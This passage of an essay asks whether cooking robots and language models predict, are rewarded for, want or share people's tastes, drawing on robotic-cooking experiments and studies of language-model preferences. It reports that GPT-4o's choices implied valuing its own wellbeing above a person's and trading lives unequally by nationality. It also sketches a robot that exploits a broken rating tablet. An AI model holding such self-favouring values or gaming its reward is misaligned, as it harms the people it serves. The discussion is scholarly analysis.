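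Machines can also learn from comparisons without scores. *Nesterov's method of dichotomy via Order Oracle* (2024) describes a search for one person's favourite mixture of water, sugar and citric acid, in which each answer rules out part of the range. After 20 comparisons, the remaining range was a sixteenth of its original size. The paper warns that answers may vary with the taster's mood. Robots can learn how people want them to move in a similar way. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) favours rankings for this because people can give them without expertise in controlling robots.

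### Omelettes out of ten

An early attempt to let diners improve a robot's cooking came from the University of Cambridge in 2020. *Improving Robotic Cooking using Batch Bayesian Optimization*, by Junge, Hughes and colleagues, describes an industrial robot arm that made omelettes with ordinary kitchen tools. The robot could vary the salt and pepper (up to 10 shakes of each), the whisking (up to 12 seconds), the mixing in the pan (up to 10 turns) and the cooking time (3.5 to 8.5 minutes). A person then scored the omelette in whole numbers from 0 to 10 for flavour, appearance and texture. The robot made 73 omelettes, and the team tuned its settings to the scores of eight people.

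The team used Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings when each trial takes a lot of time or resources. A program uses the scores so far to estimate how good an untried omelette would be and how uncertain that estimate is. In the sequential version, the program chose the settings for each omelette after receiving the score for the last one, and nobody could change a score later. In the batch version, the robot made ten omelettes with widely spread settings that the team had fixed in advance. The diner could revise any score along the way, and the program calculated the best settings at the end.

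Revising scores helps because a 7 has no fixed meaning. It depends on the omelettes someone has eaten before and on what they expect this robot to produce. Junge and colleagues call this the "grounding problem". A diner who gives the first omelette an 8 may regret it when the fourth turns out much better. The batch version also let three people share the same ten omelettes. The robot then made each of them omelettes based on their own scores.

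Both the settings and the scores varied about twice as much in the batch version, which gave the program more to learn from. Junge and colleagues also report that the food improved more in this version. But their measure multiplies the rise in a person's scores by the variance of the settings, so the batch version would have shown a bigger improvement even if the scores had risen equally in both. They had too little data to analyse individual diners. Still, in the University of Cambridge's *A good egg*, Fumiya Iida, one of the researchers, says the omelettes tasted "much better than expected".

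BakeBot's reward measured how well a plan fitted the recipe's text. The omelette robot's standard came from the people who ate the food, although the robot could not detect how salty an omelette was.

### A probe in the scrambled eggs

The same laboratory later gave a robot a salt sensor. Sochacki, Abdulali and Iida (2022), in *Mastication-Enhanced Taste-Based Classification of Multi-Ingredient Dishes for Robotic Cooking*, start from the fact that chewing changes what people taste, as when a piece of tomato releases its juice. Electronic tongues usually miss this because technicians blend solid food to a pulp before testing it. (An electronic tongue combines several sensors, none of them very selective, with software that recognises patterns in their readings, according to the standard definition in *Electrochemical Sensors as a Tool for Taste Perception in Pharmaceutical Products*.)

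The Cambridge robot had a single probe, which measured how easily electricity passed through the food; salt makes it pass more easily. A person cooked nine dishes of six scrambled eggs each, with 0, 3 or 6 tomatoes and 0, 1.2 or 2.4 g of salt. The robot pushed the probe into each dish at 324 points, and again after a mixer had imitated chewing. A program then had to identify the dish from a random selection of the readings.

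The program scored an F1 of 0.55 when given only the average reading from the pulp. (F1 combines how often a program's identifications are right with the share of cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.) It scored 0.93 when given the average and the spread of the readings both before and after mixing. Two dishes can have the same average saltiness but different amounts of tomato, and before mixing the tomato shows up as patches that conduct electricity less well.

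The result is less impressive than it looks because the training and test readings came from the same nine dishes. The program could recognise a plate of eggs the robot had already sampled, but it might not have recognised the same recipe cooked again the next day. The University of Cambridge's *Taste of the future* says the robot was trained to assess whether food is seasoned enough, but the experiment didn't test that, and the program had no information about which eggs anybody liked.

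The rating robot in the running example combines a sensor with people's preferences. The omelette robot had only the preferences, and the egg robot had only the sensor.

### Learning to serve since 2022

Sensors have improved since then. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *AI-powered Device Enables Human-like Taste Perception* (2025) describes a graphene oxide device that works in liquid and, after training, recognises sour, bitter, salty and sweet tastes, as well as coffee and cola, with over 90% accuracy. But recognising a flavour doesn't show whether people want it. In *Incorporating Cricket Powder into Salad Dressing*, an electronic tongue detected more savoury flavour as the researchers added more powdered cricket. They caution that such instruments can't fully replicate human judgments of whether food is acceptable.

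Another approach is to replace the human judge. *Robotic Optimization of Powdered Beverages Leveraging Computer Vision and Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes a robot that makes powdered cappuccino and uses a camera to estimate how people would react to the foam's appearance. This avoids a limit the omelette team faced, since they could serve each person only so many omelettes. The risk is that the robot will optimize something the camera measures but drinkers don't care about.

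Language models can predict some food choices without sensors or tasting. *What can large language models do for sustainable food?* (2025) compared models' predictions about dishes on a menu with how often people ordered them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 85% of the time where the difference in orders was largest, though these should be the easiest cases. In bGlobal's *AI се насочва към хранителната индустрия*, a sensory scientist at the University of California, Davis, is more sceptical. She or he argues that predicting what an average consumer would taste is close to impossible, because people perceive the same chemicals differently depending on their genes, culture and experience.

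Robots that help people eat have to learn what each person likes. In a web study for *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025), 60 people judged a simulated feeding robot's choices over five meals, including where it put the plate, which dip it offered and whether it spoke. After feedback on the first meal, people significantly preferred its choices, and its predictions about them kept improving. Participants in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) wanted to be able to show a robot what they liked, such as how large to cut the pieces. One participant thought the robot should learn this without knowing about their disabilities.

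In many commercial kitchens, people still do the learning, and the machines are closer to the step robot than to the rating robot. China Daily reports that the Changsha robot that makes chili fried pork works from chefs' recipes turned into data, which the company can adjust to regional tastes. CCTV News' *当人工智能遇上人间烟火 解锁AI新“食”尚* (2026) describes Zhu Xin, a Nanjing chef who has taught kitchen robots more than 3,000 dishes by entering oil temperatures, timings and seasoning. Zhu uses the time this saves to develop new dishes and talk to customers about the food.

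### Predicting, being rewarded, wanting and sharing

Suppose a diner likes soup with only 4 g of salt, and a machine serves exactly that. This could involve several things, and a hired cook can have any of them without the others.

| | What it involves | Evidence for it | In a hired cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the liking | Expecting the diner to prefer 4 g | Correct forecasts about new soups | She knows what the regulars enjoy |
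| Being rewarded for satisfying it | A score or payment that depends on the diner's verdict and affects behaviour | Behaviour changes when the reward changes | She seasons more carefully when tips depend on it |
| Wanting the diner to be satisfied | Treating the diner's enjoyment as a goal | Giving up reward so that the diner enjoys the meal | She remakes a bad soup that nobody would have complained about |
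| Sharing the liking | Preferring 4 g in one's own soup | Choosing 4 g when no one else will eat it | She makes her own supper the same way |

Predicting what people like is compatible with any motive. A cook who wanted to drive a guest away would also need to know what the guest disliked, and a market researcher can forecast a soup's sales without caring whether anybody eats it.

We can test whether a robot aims at high scores or at the diners' enjoyment only when the two conflict. Suppose the tablet that collects the diners' scores breaks and records a 10 for every soup. A robot that aimed only at high scores would no longer have a reason to season well. A robot that wanted the diners to enjoy themselves would notice the bowls coming back half full and treat the tablet as faulty. This response wouldn't be conclusive, because the makers might also have rewarded the robot for empty bowls.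 The evidence gets stronger if the robot keeps choosing the diners' enjoyment over one measure after another, including measures its makers never thought of.

The word "reward" can also mislead. The cook wants her tips and thinks about them before they arrive. In the omelette experiments, a person's scores changed the settings for later omelettes, but this didn't require anything in the program to want a high score. A robot can even keep its trained behaviour after its makers switch the rewards off. So training a machine with ratings doesn't show that it wants good ratings or wants people to be pleased.

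We can test whether a cook or robot shares a guest's taste by changing the guest's taste. If the guest comes to prefer 8 g of salt, the rating robot will add more, and so will a cook who was only serving the guest. A cook who shared the guest's old taste will also serve the guest 8 g but still use 4 g in her own soup, whereas the rating robot makes no soup for itself.

If the hired cook salts the soup on purpose, a robot wouldn't need to share the diners' tastes or care about their pleasure to do the same. But it would need a motive, as the cook has in her wages, and a score can provide one only if choosing the higher number counts as wanting it.

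A machine's friendliness is weak evidence that it is aware of the person it is helping. In *Towards a Proactive Cooking Companion for the Elderly*, Esteve, Fredriksson and colleagues (2026) had six people in their sixties make a mushroom omelette with help from a voice assistant. A hidden human operator decided when it spoke. Three people heard only instructions, and two of them found the session slow and the assistant unaware of what they were doing. The other three also heard trivia and encouragement such as "You are doing fine!", and they saw the assistant as smart and aware, although the timing was the same. The sample is very small, but recorded praise could plausibly make a machine seem to care.

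### Chefbot

*The Chefbot Thought Experiment*, which Nielsen published under the name geopolicraticus (2025), describes a more talkative machine. Chefbot is a cooking robot with a language model trained on every existing cookbook. It entertains the guests with stories about the food, in a French accent if the host likes. It can also invent a dish based on what the guests have said and which earlier meals they praised.

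Nielsen denies that this is creative. Someone could do the same thing as Chefbot, only more slowly, by writing ingredients, quantities and procedures on slips of paper, drawing slips from three bowls, and throwing out the hopeless combinations, such as a cup of salt with a teaspoon of flour.

Nielsen then adds sensors that imitate a tongue and a mechanism that imitates chewing. In a more gruesome version, engineers grow a living head that is only a nose and mouth, and connect its nerves to the computer. Chefbot could then compare its readings with the guests' reactions and keep what worked. But Nielsen says it still "wouldn't know what anything tastes like", because it doesn't know or taste anything.

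A reader replied that people also taste through receptors, which produce a pattern that identifies what is in the mouth. The brain processes that pattern and somehow produces the experience of taste. The reader saw no reason in principle why a later Chefbot with a different design couldn't do the same.

The living head makes this reply hard to dismiss. Its tongue has the same kind of receptors as the cook's and sends the same kind of signals, so whatever Chefbot lacks must lie in what happens to those signals after they leave the tongue. Saptarshi Das, who works on electronic tongues at Penn State, points out that experiencing food involves the gustatory cortex, a region of the brain, as well as the tongue. Nielsen gives no reason why a computer couldn't do what that region does, apart from repeating that Chefbot knows nothing, but the reader gives no reason to think that it could. The cook's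 experience starts with a receptor pattern, but that doesn't mean every machine with such a pattern has an experience.

The reader also mentions a friend who can no longer smell but remembers what smelling was like, and wonders whether someone born without the sense could ever understand it. Such a person, like the cook who can't smell her own thyme, could still want the guests to enjoy the soup. Nielsen's argument is therefore mainly about sharing a liking. If it succeeds, Chefbot doesn't enjoy its own cooking. Whether it wants the guests to enjoy dinner is a separate question, and its language model may be more relevant to that than its tongue.

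### The choices language models make

Language models learn from text full of human likes and dislikes. When developers then train them to give high-scoring answers, the scores often come from a separate program called a reward model. The reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers, typically with the Bradley–Terry formula. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) warns against confusing the reward model's scores with the language model's own values. Similarly, the scores in the rating robot's model describe what the diners like.

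To look for a language model's own values, they asked it to choose. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models say which of two they would prefer, with the order of the options switched to cancel out any habit of picking the first. They then fitted a relative of the Bradley–Terry model. Each outcome has a bell curve of possible scores, with average μ and spread σ, and the chance that a model prefers x to y is

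Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>)/√(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ turns a distance on a standard bell curve into a probability.

The scores fitted the choices of larger language models better. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences, such as x over y, y over z and z over x, in about a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, below 1% of sets were circular. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the scores from activity inside the models. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest score more than 60% of the time.

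Some of the preferences were alarming, and probably no one had trained the models to have them. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models.

But a model can have consistent preferences without being motivated by them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first confirmed that the models' choices were consistent, since scores fitted to some of the choices predicted 94% of the rest. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The model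 ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Three other language models, which weren't told about the prize, judged which piece was better.

If the rankings worked like desires, the models should have written better for outcomes they preferred. The judges favoured the writing for preferred outcomes 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The models had room to improve, since judges preferred their work 77% of the time when the prompt stressed how important it was to do well. Describing the model as "world-class" rather than "skilled" produced work that judges preferred in 61% of comparisons. The work got worse when the prize was something harmful, and judges preferred it to work done for no stated prize in only about 40% of comparisons.

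Someone could object that a conscientious cook would score 50% on such a test, because she likes some guests more than others but takes the same care over everyone's soup. The models might also have treated the sponsor as fictional. The drop in quality for harmful prizes counts somewhat against that, though training to avoid harmful requests could explain the drop even if the models didn't believe the prize was real. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the models want anything, but makes it much harder to infer wants from consistent choices alone.

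The choices also depend on the job the model is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models. They asked the same questions either on their own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Some questions were matters of opinion, such as which of two countries has "better vibes". All five models leaned more towards countries in the Global South when writing a video script than they did on average. The models' broad ranking of 50 other outcomes stayed mostly the same across contexts, but the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in different regions, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. Trhlik and colleagues suggest thinking of a model's preferences as a set of stances, one for each context.

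Wording alone can greatly change which option a language model chooses. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem that set individual interests against group interests. The models chose one of the options 4.3% of the time in the first version and 68.8% in the second.

People's choices also shift with wording and company. The cook may praise plain food to her doctor and rich food to her friends. So shifting choices don't show that a model has no preferences, but they make it risky to treat its answers in one setting as its "real" preferences.

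### Wanting a party, or playing someone who does

The case that some AI systems already want things is stronger for language agents, which add memory and planning to a language model. In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini discuss agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a file in plain English that records its observations, goals and plans. The language model selects the important memories, draws general conclusions from them, and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen.

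One agent's starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the other residents, asked them what they would like to do, and worked their answers into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the agent appears to have a desire on several leading theories. On the dispositional theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The agent's invitations fit that description. The agent also qualifies on interpretive theories such as Dennett's, because its conversations would be hard to explain without a desire to hold the party.

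Under some theories, the agent would have no desires. If wanting a party means being disposed to feel pleasure at the thought of it, an agent that can't feel anything can't want one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act from duty without pleasure and still want to do what is right. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats consciousness and a robust kind of agency as separate reasons why an AI system might have interests that count morally. It argues only that such systems are a realistic possibility in the near future.

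The rival view is that these systems model or imitate human wants. A language model has learned what people who want to hold a party tend to write and do, so it can continue a story about such a person. A novelist can do the same without wanting a party. The findings of Trhlik and colleagues fit this view quite well, since we would expect a model that has learned from many kinds of writer to choose differently when it writes in different styles. Keshet's argument that a model's words have only borrowed meaning would also support this view, because a borrowed "I want" wouldn't express a want.

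However, the comparison with a novelist has a weakness. We can call the novelist's party imaginary because other wants, such as finishing the chapter or paying the rent, explain why she writes about it. When she stops writing, she does nothing about the party. The Smallville agent went on organising its party, and it isn't clear what other wants would explain the performance. If it had none, the agent was less like an actor and more like a puppet or someone who simply wanted a party.

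Defenders of the puppet view can point out that a language agent's goals are written in a file that a programmer can edit. Renaming a goal "G0034" throughout an AgentSpeak program would not change what the program does, but the wording of a language agent's goal matters because the model takes it as input. Suppose Chefbot's file says "You want the guests to enjoy the soup." Chefbot might add 3 g of salt instead of 8, watch whether the guests finish their bowls, and admit to a mistake that nobody had noticed. On the dispositional theory, it would then want the guests to be satisfied. But if a programmer changed the line to "You want the guests to leave early", Chefbot might oversalt the soup just as resourcefully.

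That is a good reason to say the want came from the programmer, but a weaker reason to say Chefbot never had it, since altering the connections in the cook's brain could change what she wants too.
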